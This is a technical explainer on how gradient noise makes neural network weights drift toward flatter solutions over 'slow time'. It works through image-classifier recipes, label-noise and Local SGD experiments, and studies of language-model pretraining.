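The weights can converge to the manifold even when slow time is infinite. In the valley model, the fluctuations vanish whenever the learning rate goes to zero slowly enough for the weights to keep settling. A rate of η₀/k^a at step k meets this requirement for any a between 0 and 1, and its slow time is infinite if a is at most ½. But slow time can be infinite and still grow too slowly to be useful in practice. With η₀ = 0.1 and a = ½, it grows as the logarithm of the number of steps, and seed A would need about 10^112 steps, compared with about 17,000 for a = ¼.

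Modern schedules mostly avoid this problem because they stretch to fit the planned length of the run. At a fixed peak rate, doubling the length of a cosine run doubles both its fast time and its slow time. Li, Wang and colleagues give a separate reason to prefer such schedules. They proved that, in their model, no decreasing schedule fixed in absolute steps achieves the best rate of improvement as runs get longer, even if one retunes its starting value for each run. Under 1/k decay, for example, fast time grows only logarithmically, so the loss itself improves too slowly.

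### What early stopping removes

Early stopping removes the slow time that the remaining steps would have added. Stopped halfway, a constant-rate run loses half its slow time, a cosine run loses only 8%, and the schedule with two tenfold drops loses 0.5%. The effect also depends heavily on what triggers the stop.

If training stops as soon as the training error reaches zero, the weights can have drifted very little. Fitting the data takes roughly the same fast time at any learning rate. At a constant rate, slow time is η times fast time, so a lower rate leaves less drift by the time the network fits the data. For seed A, a fast time of 1 reduces the initial error more than a thousandfold. This takes 100 steps at η = 0.01, during which persistent label noise would remove about 1% of q. At η = 0.001, it takes 1,000 steps and the noise would remove about 0.1%. A classifier reaches zero training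 error when it labels every training example correctly. The cross-entropy loss is still positive at that point, so gradient noise would have kept moving the weights if training had continued.

Validation error can reach its minimum before the network has fitted every training example, if overfitting starts early. In other cases, predictions on new data keep improving long after the training error reaches zero, as they did in the matrix-sensing experiment of Blanc and colleagues. A validation rule would let such a run continue if the improvement is fast enough to notice.

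The drift becomes harder to notice as the learning rate decays. *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging* used a patience of ten epochs on CIFAR-10, so training stopped after ten epochs without improvement. With a batch size of 32 and 80% of the data used for training, ten epochs is 12,500 steps, which is a slow time of 125 at a learning rate of 0.1 but only 0.0125 at 0.001. A flat validation curve late in the schedule may therefore mean either that the selection is finished or that the learning rate is too low for the drift to show.

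Some researchers run the whole schedule and then choose a model from some point in it. Only the slow time up to that point counts then. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016), which introduced the DenseNet image classifier, did this for photographs of house numbers, choosing the model with the lowest validation error during training. For the final CIFAR runs, it used all 50,000 training images and reported the error at the end of training.

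### A standard image recipe

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced ResNet, a family of image classifiers, and described its CIFAR-10 training recipe in enough detail to calculate slow time. The recipe uses SGD with momentum 0.9, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1. The learning rate falls tenfold after 32,000 steps and again after 48,000, and training ends after 64,000. The researchers chose this length using a validation split and did not stop the run early based on validation error.

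Momentum of 0.9 makes the effective learning rate ten times the stated one, assuming the usual running-sum form. The calculation is then:

| Steps | Stated rate | Effective rate | Fast time | Slow time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 32,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Next 16,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,600 | 160 |
| Last 16,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 160 | 1.6 |
| Total | | | 33,760 | about 32,160 |

If we ignored momentum, slow time would be only 322. The second half of the run contributes 0.5% of the total. The 110-layer version starts at a stated learning rate of 0.01 for about 400 steps, because 0.1 was slightly too high at first. This lower starting rate reduces slow time by about 1%.

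A slow time of 32,160 is more than 12,000 times what seed A needs when δ = 0.5. But the slow time needed to shrink the remaining distance by a factor F along one direction is 4 ln F / (c a), where c is the noise strength and a is the trace's curvature in that direction. The recipe doesn't determine F, c or a, so the ratio doesn't show that the selection finishes 12,000 times over.

Weaker noise alone can reverse the conclusion. In the two-weight model, reducing δ from 0.5 to 0.005 raises the slow time that seed A needs from 2.6 to about 26,000, which is 80% of the recipe's total. With δ = 0.001, seed A needs about 650,000, or twenty times the total. In a real classifier, the noise also changes during training, usually weakening as the network becomes more confident. Each step's squared learning rate must then be weighted by the noise variance at that step.

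The curvature matters just as much. Suppose the residuals have a typical size of 0.5 and partly cancel within each batch of 128, so that c is about 0.002. The remaining distance along a direction then shrinks a hundredfold within this recipe only if the curvature a is at least 0.3. If the residuals are ten times smaller, a must be at least 30. A network with millions of directions along its manifold could easily have some above the threshold and some below it. The distance matters less because it enters only through a logarithm.

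Differences in batch size also make comparisons between recipes misleading. The CIFAR recipe for DenseNet has the same starting learning rate and momentum as ResNet's, with tenfold drops in the rate at 50% and 75% of 300 epochs. Its batch size is 64, so it runs for about 234,000 steps and has a slow time of about 118,000, which is 3.7 times ResNet's. Halving the batch size also doubles the noise variance for the same residuals, so DenseNet's potential drift is about seven times ResNet's. This estimate assumes that the two networks have similar residuals and manifolds.

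ResNet's normalization layers change the calculation again. Once weight decay has balanced the noise in a fully normalized network, the squared effective rate is 2ηλ/σ², where σ² is the total noise variance at weight length 1. With η = 1 and this recipe's weight decay of λ = 0.0001, the first 32,000 steps have a slow time of about 6.4/σ². This estimate is rough because ResNet's last layer has no normalization after it and the balance takes a few thousand steps to reach. But it shows that the figure of 32,160 depends on the scale of the weights as well as the schedule.

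The theory also may not apply. It assumes that the learning rate times the steepness is small in every steep direction, a condition that is hard to meet at an effective rate of 1.

Slow time is more useful for comparing two schedules for the same network, data and batch size. Keeping the ResNet recipe's initial rate for another 16,000 steps would raise slow time by 50%, while adding those steps at the end would raise it by 0.005%.

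## Image-classifier experiments that vary training length

A recipe's slow time shows how much drift it could produce, but not how much is needed. To find out, researchers can train the same classifier for different lengths of time, or speed up the drift in a run of fixed length, and see whether the result changes. If accuracy or sharpness changes, the weights have moved, though they may still be far from where the drift would eventually take them. Most of this evidence dates from 2020 to 2023 and comes from networks that are small by today's standards, trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

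### Starting from solutions that generalize badly

The clearest demonstration is a 2021 experiment by Damian and colleagues. They started a ResNet-18 classifier at weights that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but did badly on test images, then trained it with label noise. The network had already fitted its training data, so any improvement on test images had to come mainly from movement among solutions.

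They prepared two starting points. The first came from 2,000 epochs of full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76%. To make the second deliberately bad, they copied every image ten times, blanked out a random 10% of the pixels in each copy and gave all 500,000 copies random labels. After the network had memorized these, they trained it for 1,000 epochs on the real data at a learning rate of 0.01. It fitted the real labels, but its test accuracy was only 48%.

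The last stage of both preparations used smoothed labels, so switching to random flips added noise without changing the loss surface.

From each starting point, Damian and colleagues ran SGD for 1,000 epochs with a batch size of 256, flipping each label with probability 0.2 at every step. They used no weight decay or data augmentation. The learning rate rose steadily for 300 epochs, then stayed at its peak, η, for 700. Each run took about 195,000 steps and had a slow time of 156,000 × η², nearly five times that of the standard ResNet recipe at the same effective peak rate.

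From the 76% start, label noise raised test accuracy to that of ordinary minibatch SGD started from random weights. From the 48% start, accuracy came within 1% of the same baseline. The Hessian trace fell during training, and a lower trace correlated closely with higher test accuracy. These figures are medians of three runs.

The sharpness curves are estimates, because calculating the trace of a large network's Hessian takes a lot of compute. Damian and colleagues instead used the size of the gradient noise, averaged over each epoch. With random label flips, the covariance of the noise at a solution is proportional to the Hessian, so the noise's total variance is proportional to the trace. The estimate is less reliable when the network is some way from a solution.

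The experiment shows that label noise can move a real classifier a long way in 1,000 epochs, but not that the selection had finished by then. Higher learning rates gave a stronger effect over the same number of epochs. The simplest explanation is that the runs at lower rates needed more epochs, but a higher rate also penalizes the steepest directions more heavily, so runs at different rates may have been approaching different solutions. Continuing the runs at every learning rate until the trace stopped falling would help to separate these explanations.

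Ordinary SGD reached the same accuracy from random weights, without the 1,000 epochs spent moving away from a bad solution. In a normal run, much of the useful selection among solutions may therefore happen while the network is still fitting its data, before any slow drift along the manifold.

### Label noise in a run of ordinary length

More recently, Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from the beginning with label noise. Their runs lasted 160 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, without momentum or weight decay. Flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of labels raised test accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points compared with clean labels. The networks trained with noise also kept more of their accuracy when the researchers deleted a given share of the weights.

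So label noise makes a measurable difference within a run of ordinary length. But the noise was present from the first step, so it could have changed how the network fitted the data as well as where it drifted afterwards. The final accuracies don't separate the two effects.

Their step bound for two-layer linear networks covers only the start of the movement. Such a network begins in the lazy regime, where the weights barely change even though the output does. Zhang and colleagues count a network as lazy while no neuron's incoming weights have moved further than 1/√m from where they started. Every neuron is guaranteed to have moved further than that within 384 √(log m) / (σ² η² √m) steps, for m neurons and label noise of variance σ². With m = 10,000, σ = 1 and η = 0.01, this is about 117,000 steps, nearly twice the length of the standard ResNet recipe. A neuron's incoming weights start with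 a length of about 1, so the bound guarantees a movement of only 1% in that time.

These settings only illustrate the formula, because the theorem doesn't cover them for realistic inputs. The theorem requires η to be at most 1/C^96, where C is a constant at least as large as the length of the longest input. If C is 2, η must be at most about 10^−29. The correct solution's length must also be at most m^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 neurons.

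Direct calculation shows that an SGD step in this network multiplies the error on its training example by about 1 − ηm. Training therefore diverges unless η is below about 2/m, which is 0.0002 for 10,000 neurons. At η = 0.0001, the formula gives 1.2 billion steps.

The formula is also very conservative. Once the network has fitted its data, label noise shrinks the squared length of a neuron's incoming weights by an average fraction of about η²σ² per step. A 1% change in length should therefore take about 0.02/(η²σ²) steps, nearly 600 times fewer than the guarantee. At η = 0.0001, that is one or two million steps. The formula shows how the time scales with learning rate, noise and width, but its constant is a poor guide to how long a typical run needs.

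To analyze what happens next, Zhang and colleagues replaced the second layer with a simple random process that imitates the fluctuations caused by label noise. They proved that in this simplified model the neurons' average squared length falls to √η within 1/η² steps. The neurons then turn towards the correct solution. Zhang and colleagues analyzed this second stage using gradient descent without noise, and found that the final convergence takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, apart from a logarithmic factor. The shrinking is therefore the slow stage, and afterwards the network learns at the ordinary speed of fitting data.

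They also tested the lazy regime in a real architecture, training a WideResNet on only 64 CIFAR-10 images. Without label noise, the network's loss curves stayed close to those of its linearized version. With label noise, the two sets of curves diverged and the first layer's weights shrank. This fits the theory, but a test on 64 images can't establish how long the network takes to leave the lazy regime on a full data set.

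### Strengthening the drift without lengthening the run

Most classifiers train without deliberate label noise, so the more important question is how far ordinary SGD drifts. Gu and colleagues found a way to test this by studying Local SGD, a method for training on several machines. Each of K workers takes H steps on its own copy of the network, using its own small batches. The workers then average their weights and continue from the average. Ordinary parallel SGD averages the workers' gradients at every step, which is the same as setting H = 1.

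The valley picture explains why infrequent averaging strengthens the drift. Each worker's batch is K times smaller than the combined batch of parallel SGD, so its gradient noise has K times the variance. If a worker runs alone for long enough, the variance of its displacement across the valley also becomes K times larger. The push along the valley depends on the square of this displacement, so it points the same way whichever side of the valley floor a worker is on. Each worker therefore drifts up to K times as fast, and averaging preserves this common motion.

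Diffusion, however, stays at the level of parallel SGD. Each worker's random motion along the valley also has K times the variance, but the workers' random steps are independent, so averaging across the K workers divides the variance by K.

The equation that Gu and colleagues derived for the slow motion includes both effects. Its diffusion term is the same as for parallel SGD. Its drift term has an extra part that depends on H. For noise in a single direction of steepness h, the drift is

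1 + (K − 1) × [1 − (1 − e^(−z))/z], with z = 2ηHh

times as strong as in parallel SGD. The bracket measures how much of the extra displacement a worker builds up between averages. It rises from 0, when averaging is very frequent, to 1, when it is very rare. With 32 workers, the formula gives the following values.

| z = 2ηHh | Drift compared with parallel SGD |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 12.4 |
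| 10 | 28.9 |
| 100 | 31.7 |

Gu and colleagues also proved that the two methods stay close for about 1/η steps if η is small, so the difference should appear only over the longer period in which the drift acts. If Local SGD gives a better classifier within some training budget, that is evidence that the drift matters within that budget.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-56, using 32 workers and a combined batch size of 4,096, and on ImageNet with ResNet-50, using 256 workers and a combined batch size of 8,192. In most runs they kept the learning rate constant and used no momentum, so that the methods differed only in how often the workers averaged their weights.

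Local SGD generalized better than parallel SGD only when the learning rate was small and training was long enough. In some runs, it was worse for the first few epochs and then overtook parallel SGD. On CIFAR-10, it also generalized better when training started from random weights at a constant learning rate of 0.32, so a pretrained network is not essential. On ImageNet, using it from the start with a peak rate of 3.2 lowered the final accuracy. Even from a pretrained ImageNet network, its advantage disappeared at a rate of 1.6.

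That pattern fits a slow drift, but the advantage could disappear at high learning rates for more than one reason. Ordinary SGD drifts faster at those rates, so it may have less left to gain. Local SGD also becomes less stable, because workers that take large steps alone can end up too far apart for their average to be a good solution. In the ImageNet runs that started from random weights, Gu and colleagues found the loss itself hard to optimize during the high-rate stage.

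The number of local steps, H, matters for the same reason. It must be large enough for the workers to build up enough extra displacement, but small enough to keep them in the region where the theory applies. This helps explain a disagreement in earlier work. Ortiz and colleagues found in 2021 that the benefit of Local SGD usually disappeared after the next learning-rate cut. Gu and colleagues reproduced the effect with H = 24 and a cut from 0.16 to 0.016. With H fixed, that cut makes ηH ten times smaller, which weakens the boost to the drift. When they raised H to 900 after the cut, the benefit remained.

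### How far ordinary SGD had drifted

The most informative comparisons used the learning rates that worked best for ordinary SGD. Gu and colleagues continued training from a checkpoint, tuned the rate for parallel SGD within a fixed budget, and then used the same rate for Local SGD. The slow times and timescales in the table follow from their settings.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 250 epochs, 3,000 steps | 50 epochs, 7,800 steps |
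| Best learning rate for SGD | 0.5 | 0.064 |
| Slow time | 750 | 32 |
| Timescale 1/(ηλ) with weight decay λ | 4,000 steps | 156,000 steps |
| Steps between averages, H | 750 | 26 |
| Accuracy gain from Local SGD | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |

Both networks have normalization layers and use weight decay, so 1/(ηλ) is the more relevant timescale, at least roughly. The CIFAR-10 run lasted about 75% of that time, and the ImageNet run lasted 5% of it. The selection can take many multiples of 1/(ηλ) to finish, so by this estimate ordinary SGD was far from finishing it in either run.

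On ImageNet, H = 26 gave an ηH of only 1.7, compared with 375 on CIFAR-10, so Local SGD strengthened the drift in fewer directions. The ImageNet run also left much less time for even a strengthened drift to act. The smaller gain on ImageNet therefore doesn't mean that its drift was closer to finishing.

Local SGD could produce a better classifier even if ordinary SGD had nothing left to gain from a longer run, so a gain in accuracy alone does not show that the ordinary run was too short. Ordinary SGD may already have reached an equilibrium in which drift towards flatter solutions balances diffusion away from them. Local SGD would then shift that equilibrium by strengthening the drift without strengthening the diffusion.

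Longer runs of ordinary SGD should help show whether it does worse than Local SGD because it drifts more slowly or because it has a different equilibrium. Gu and colleagues trained SGD for another 3,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 at many learning rates, and it still did worse than Local SGD at a rate of 0.32. This isn't surprising at the same rate, because if Local SGD drifts 32 times as fast, 3,000 epochs of SGD produce only as much drift as 94 epochs of Local SGD. Doubling SGD's rate should raise the equivalent to about 375 epochs, by the η² law, but no rate they tried closed the gap, and SGD remained about two points behind even at a higher rate.

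Gu and colleagues attribute this partly to diffusion, which a higher learning rate strengthens along with the drift. They tested this explanation by adding workers while holding the learning rate, the local batch size and H fixed. According to their equation, adding workers leaves the drift unchanged when ηH is large but reduces the diffusion. After the same number of steps, runs with more workers were more accurate. Those runs also processed more images, though, so the reduced diffusion may not account for the whole improvement.

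With label noise, the results are much easier to interpret because diffusion along the manifold is negligible. When H is large, Local SGD and parallel SGD should follow the same path, with Local SGD moving up to K times as fast. If the faster method gives a better classifier, the slower one has probably not reached the end of the path.

The label-noise experiments by Gu and colleagues support this. They pretrained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs with 10% of labels wrong at every step. When they continued training with the same label noise, longer intervals between model averages gave higher test accuracy. VGG-16, an older image classifier, showed the same pattern. The averaged model fluctuates across the valley about as much as it would under parallel SGD with the same combined batch, so averaging alone does not explain the gain. The drift was therefore probably still unfinished after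 6,000 steps of pretraining, even with label noise added to sustain it.

They also tested the η² law. With four workers, very infrequent averaging should make the drift four times as fast, and so should doubling the learning rate of parallel SGD. They trained VGG-16 using Local SGD with a learning rate of 0.005 and 97,000 steps between averages, and using parallel SGD with a learning rate of 0.01, and the two methods reached comparable test accuracy. This is a fairly direct check of the theory in a real classifier, though matching accuracies don't prove that the weights moved equally far.

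With ordinary minibatch noise, the network may never stop moving among equal-loss solutions. The drift lowers a weighted mix of curvatures, but the weights depend on the noise, which changes as the network moves. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever. A real classifier need not cycle this way, but the time needed to finish moving under label noise doesn't necessarily apply to minibatch noise.

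### Whether more epochs can replace a high learning rate

If a classifier needed only a certain amount of slow time, a longer run could use a lower learning rate. An older experiment allows a rough test of this over a much wider range of training lengths. In *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Elsen and De (2020) trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 for 50 to 6,400 epochs.

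With a batch size of 64, these budgets run from about 39,000 to 5 million steps. The learning rate stayed constant for the first half of each run and then halved ten times during the second. This schedule has a slow time of about 0.52 times the number of steps times the square of the initial learning rate. The runs used momentum, weight decay and data augmentation. For every budget, Smith and colleagues searched separately for the initial rate that gave the highest test accuracy and the one that gave the lowest training loss.

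With batch normalization, which standardizes signals using batch averages, test accuracy improved up to about 800 epochs and then leveled off. Without it, accuracy peaked at about 400 epochs and then fell. In both cases, longer runs reached lower training loss.

With batch normalization, the best learning rate for training loss fell by a factor of 16 as the budget grew 128-fold, while the best rate for test accuracy fell by only a factor of 2. Without batch normalization, the best rate for test accuracy didn't change. The totals for the network with batch normalization compare as follows.

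| Rate chosen for | Best rate at 6,400 epochs, compared with 50 | Fast time | Slow time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 1/2 | 64 times as much | 32 times as much |
| Training loss | 1/16 | 8 times as much | half as much |

Among the runs tuned for training loss, the longest therefore had less slow time than the shortest, even though it took 128 times as many steps. The number of epochs alone is a poor guide to how far a network could have drifted.

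Normalization and weight decay complicate the comparison because, once they are in balance, drift per step is proportional to η instead of η². Total drift is then proportional to fast time. On that basis, the run tuned for loss had 8 times as much potential drift at 6,400 epochs as at 50, and the run tuned for accuracy had 64 times as much.

Neither version fits the idea that the network needs a fixed amount of drift. Over a 128-fold increase in training length, the best learning rate for accuracy fell by a factor of 2 at most. It would have had to fall by a factor of about 11 to hold slow time constant, or by a factor of 128 if drift followed fast time. A high rate could also always be best because more drift helps however long the run is, but accuracy did not keep rising after 800 epochs, as it should have in that case.

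Extra steps at a lower learning rate don't seem to replace the effect of a high one. Smith and colleagues argue that this effect occurs early in training. They also chose the initial and final learning rates independently. Beyond 400 epochs, the best initial rate for test accuracy stayed constant, while the best final rate fell quickly as the epoch budget grew. The initial rate also mattered more than the final one. They conclude that training has a preferred early noise level, set by the ratio of learning rate to batch size, and that rapidly decaying the learning rate later preserves the effect of that noise.

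Accuracy could level off by 800 epochs even if the selection hasn't finished. The drift could have ended, but it could also have stopped affecting predictions on test images, or the noise could have become too weak as the training loss fell. In the network without batch normalization, accuracy fell after 400 epochs even though the training loss kept improving, much as in ordinary overfitting, so the accuracy curve gives no sign that the weights had stopped moving.

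A fixed-length experiment in the same paper shows that accuracy and drift are only loosely connected. Smith and colleagues trained the WideResNet with batch normalization for 9,765 steps at different batch sizes, again tuning the learning rate for each. The last column gives the potential drift per step under the SGD law, η²/B, relative to a batch size of 2,048, assuming the residuals are equally large in every run.

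| Batch size B | Best effective rate η | Test accuracy | Training loss | Relative drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8 | 94.9% | 0.058 | 1 |
| 4,096 | 16 | 94.7% | 0.025 | 2 |
| 8,192 | 4 | 94.6% | 0.017 | 1/16 |
| 16,384 | 32 | 92.5% | 0.019 | 2 |

The network trained with the largest batch in the table fitted the training data better than the one trained with a batch of 2,048, but was 2.4 points less accurate on test images. All the runs took the same number of steps, so longer training doesn't explain the smaller batch's higher test accuracy. This is good evidence that gradient noise helps generalization.

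It is weaker evidence that drift along the manifold is responsible. The run with a batch size of 8,192 had a sixteenth of the potential drift of the most accurate run, but its accuracy was only 0.3 points lower. The residuals were probably smaller in the runs with lower training loss, which would change the last column. An effective rate of 32 may also be far too high for the small-η law to apply. Even so, a large difference in estimated drift need not produce a large difference in accuracy.

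On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues lowered the learning rate of Local SGD from 0.32 to 0.064 without losing accuracy, provided they also trained for longer and adjusted H. Those runs started from a network that had already trained for 250 epochs at rates of up to 3.2, so it had been through the early, noisy stage that Smith and colleagues consider most important.

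## Language-model training, where the loss never reaches zero

Image classifiers see the same pictures many times and usually fit nearly all of them. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, it sees most of that text only once, and its loss is still falling when the run ends. The drift caused by gradient noise therefore competes with ordinary learning throughout the run.

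### Slow directions instead of a manifold

An equal-loss manifold needs more weights than equations. Large language models have far fewer weights than equations, because each token they are trained to predict adds one. *K2-V2* (2025) documents a model with 70 billion weights trained on 12.25 trillion tokens, or 175 predictions per weight. Many of these predictions conflict, so no setting of the weights fits them all.

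Some directions remain exactly flat because the weights are partly redundant. In a standard attention layer, for example, doubling the query weight matrix and halving the key weight matrix leaves the output unchanged. Along the other nearly flat directions, the loss still falls slowly.

A slope g along the floor moves the weights by ηg per step, while the drift moves them by an amount proportional to η². At seed A's end point, with η = 0.01 and label noise of δ = 0.5, the drift is about 0.00007 per step, so an opposing slope of 0.007 would stop it. At η = 0.001, a slope of 0.0007 would be enough. Lowering the learning rate therefore favors low loss over flatness, as in the tilted valley that Yang and colleagues studied.

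Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, describe the same competition as a probability. In their continuous-time model, the long-run probability of finding the weights in a given basin depends on

loss + (τ/2) × log of the product of the Hessian eigenvalues

where τ is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The lower this sum, the more probable the basin. A basin whose loss is 0.01 higher is equally probable if its logarithm is lower by 0.02/τ, so halving the noise doubles the advantage in flatness that it needs. The formula describes an equilibrium and gives no time for reaching it.

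Zhou and colleagues also trained models with 170 million weights for 20,480 steps, using batches of 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens. Smaller batches gave wider basins, judging by how quickly the loss rose along a random direction, but also higher loss. The wider basins fit the formula, but because the runs reached different losses, the comparison does not isolate movement at equal loss.

### The next word as label noise

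One document continues "she ordered a cup of" with "tea" and another with "coffee". Each training example contains only one of the possible continuations, in effect drawn at random. Even a model with exactly the right probabilities therefore has a nonzero residual on almost every token, so minibatch noise persists without artificial label errors.

This noise also has the right shape. Suppose only two words are possible and the model gives the first a probability p. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the log-odds is p − 1 when the first word appears and p when the second does. If the first word really does appear with frequency p, the mean gradient is zero and its variance is

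p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The second derivative of the loss with respect to the log-odds is also p(1 − p). For p = 0.9, both are 0.09.

The equality also holds for the weights of a whole network when the model matches the data distribution. Each weight affects the gradient variance and the curvature through the same derivatives of the output. The rest of the Hessian averages to zero because the residuals do. The covariance of the gradient therefore equals the Hessian, which is the label-noise condition. Statisticians call this equality the Bartlett identity.

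*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses the identity to extend the limiting equation of Li, Wang and Arora to language models. It proves that SGD on fresh text, starting from a model that matches the distribution, lowers the trace of the Hessian along the manifold of such models. With batch size B, the coefficient ¼ in the equation becomes 1/(4B). The proof covers models that fill in a hidden word, but the identity also holds for next-word prediction. Like the original theorem, this result gives no finishing time.

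The factor 1/B would make the drift extremely slow under SGD, because K2-V2 uses batches of 9.8 million tokens. Adam largely removes this factor when noise makes up most of the gradient. In their grid of runs with 164 million weights, Li and colleagues found that noise outweighed the average gradient throughout training at a batch size of 512 sequences, while the average gradient was larger at 8,192 sequences.

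Real models have not reached the point where the identity holds exactly, which Liu and colleagues (2022) call the saturation regime. They wrote that reaching it on real large-scale text was computationally challenging. In *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model with 1 billion weights reached a validation loss of 1.826, and one with 3 billion weights reached 1.606. The smaller model had therefore not matched the distribution of the text, because a larger model could not have improved on it by 0.22 if it had. Doubling the training data lowered the larger model's loss further, to 1.591.

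Away from saturation, the residuals contain systematic errors as well as random draws, so the noise need not favor flat solutions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves a model in which SGD favors flat minima only if the label noise is equally strong in every output dimension. With unequal noise, SGD can converge to arbitrarily sharp solutions. Uncertainty in text is very unequal, since some words are nearly certain and others are hard to predict. If the model matches the data distribution perfectly, SGD still favors flat minima because the curvature of the cross-entropy varies with the uncertainty by the same amount, but this is not guaranteed while the model is still learning.

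### Lowering the noise in mid-run

If noise leads a language model to a different solution, the difference should persist after the noise drops. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023) by training GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on C4, a collection of web text. They used Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.0006, without weight decay. One run used batches of 512 sequences throughout. Another began with batches of 64, which have eight times the noise variance, and switched to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60% of the way through.

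The second run's loss fell sharply after the switch and then followed the low-noise run's curve with a delay. The noise had slowed the run's progress somewhat, but the rest of its loss curve looked the same.

Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the predictions directly. They used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. For example, if one model gives two words probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1.

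The distance is an average over 32,000 text samples and three pairs of seeds, with models compared at equal loss. Soon after the switch, the formerly noisy model was almost exactly as far from a low-noise model as two low-noise models with different seeds were from each other. A run that stayed noisy remained further away.

ResNet-18 behaved the same way on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic set of 5 million images, when the batch size rose from 32 to 512 after 1,500 of 12,000 steps. The result also held when the image classifiers started from identical weights.

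Vyas and colleagues conclude that noisy runs follow roughly the same path as noiseless gradient descent, as long as most data are new. The pattern fails when training repeats a small data set many times. Small batches eventually reached a lower test loss than large ones on 100 million tokens of C4, 50,000 CIFAR-5m images or a tenth of ImageNet. The pattern also fails for the weights themselves, partly because networks can differ in the order of their neurons. They also cite a toy problem in which noise moves the weights out of a sharp minimum that gradient descent can't leave.

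However, the distance between seeds is a lenient standard. If noise shifted the predictions by a fifth of that distance, the total distance would grow by only about 2%, assuming the two shifts are perpendicular. The experiment rules out a large effect of noise on predictions, but it could easily miss a small, consistent one.

Later experiments confirm the result for the loss at much larger scale. In *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1.1 billion weights on up to 1 trillion tokens. Whenever they raised the batch size, the loss soon joined the curve of a run that had used the larger batch from the start. In one run this happened after each of three increases. They explain this catch-up with the linear model behind the optimal-schedule results, in which the effect of old gradient noise fades.

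Zhou and colleagues saw the same merging of loss curves and found that dividing the learning rate by 16 had nearly the same effect as multiplying the batch size by 16. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), a run with a growing batch size took 43% fewer steps than a small-batch run and reached a slightly lower loss, and its downstream results suggested no harm.

These experiments don't repeat the comparison of individual predictions. The merging curves are also hard to reconcile with the claim that small batches lead to a different, wider basin, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't fully explain the merging. The simplest explanation is that the fluctuations across the valley disappear quickly, while any difference in position along the floor has too little effect on the loss to be visible.

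### Different models at the same loss

Language models that make the same predictions can have different internal features, and those features matter when someone adapts a model to another task. Liu and colleagues studied this using artificial text whose true word probabilities they could calculate, so they knew how close each model was to the lowest possible loss. One data set came from a random grammar and another from a hidden Markov model, in which each word depends on an unseen state that changes at random.

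They trained with AdamW at a batch size of 4,096 for more than 30,000 steps. After the pretraining loss leveled off, the trace of the Hessian kept falling, and accuracy on downstream tasks rose by a further 1.6% on the grammar data and 4.0% on the Markov data. The tasks were to identify hidden features of the text, such as a symbol in a sentence's grammatical structure.

They also deliberately trained a model to have low loss but poor features. The table compares it with an ordinary model of the same size (235 million weights) on one of the grammar tasks.

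| Training | Pretraining loss | Downstream accuracy | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.20 | 55.7% | 8.0 |
| Deliberately poor features | 3.20 | 50.2% | 19.3 |

A more extreme comparison used a lookup table that supplied the exact word probabilities and so had the lowest possible loss, 3.196. On another grammar task, a simple classifier scored 39.7% using those probabilities and 49.2% using the features of an ordinary transformer with a loss of 3.204.

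These results are compatible with those of Vyas and colleagues. Near the lowest possible loss, all models make almost the same predictions, so the total variation distance between them would be close to zero even if their features were very different.

The evidence that noise caused the late improvement is indirect. Liu and colleagues could have tested this directly by continuing training from the same checkpoint with much weaker noise, but they did not. Their theorem covers SGD, but they trained with AdamW, and Adam's drift lowers a different measure of sharpness. Some of the improvement could also have come from the last small reductions in loss.

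Tests on real data support the claim that loss does not fully determine downstream performance. Chen and colleagues developed an optimizer, Nexus, that favors weights at which the gradients from different batches of text point in similar directions. A 3-billion-weight model trained with Nexus reached a loss of 1.602 and scored 59% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 1.606 and 44% for AdamW. The gain in mathematics disappeared when the learning rate followed a cosine decay schedule instead, with Nexus scoring 59% and AdamW 60%. Nexus still had higher average accuracy over eight tests under both schedules, by 3.2 and 2.4 points.

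Nexus changes the solution through a deliberate bias in its updates, so its success doesn't show that ordinary gradient noise has a similar effect. Doubling the training data raised AdamW's average accuracy only from 37.1% to 38.0%, still below the 40.3% that Nexus had reached with half the data. Chen and colleagues also compared AdamW with Muon, another optimizer for language models, and found that the two had almost the same downstream loss at equal pretraining loss.

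Training settings that affect the drift can matter too. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), models that differed only in weight decay sometimes had similar pretraining losses but performed differently after further training. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that higher peak learning rates and shorter final decay reduced sharpness. These models also lost less of what they had learned when fine-tuned or compressed, although their pretraining loss was not always better. Both changes increase slow time, so a drift towards flatter solutions would produce this result, but a higher peak rate also affects learning in other ways.

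*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian in models trained on chemical data. The trace changed during pretraining but did not reliably predict performance on later tasks. The close relationship that Liu and colleagues found in artificial text therefore does not hold for every kind of data.

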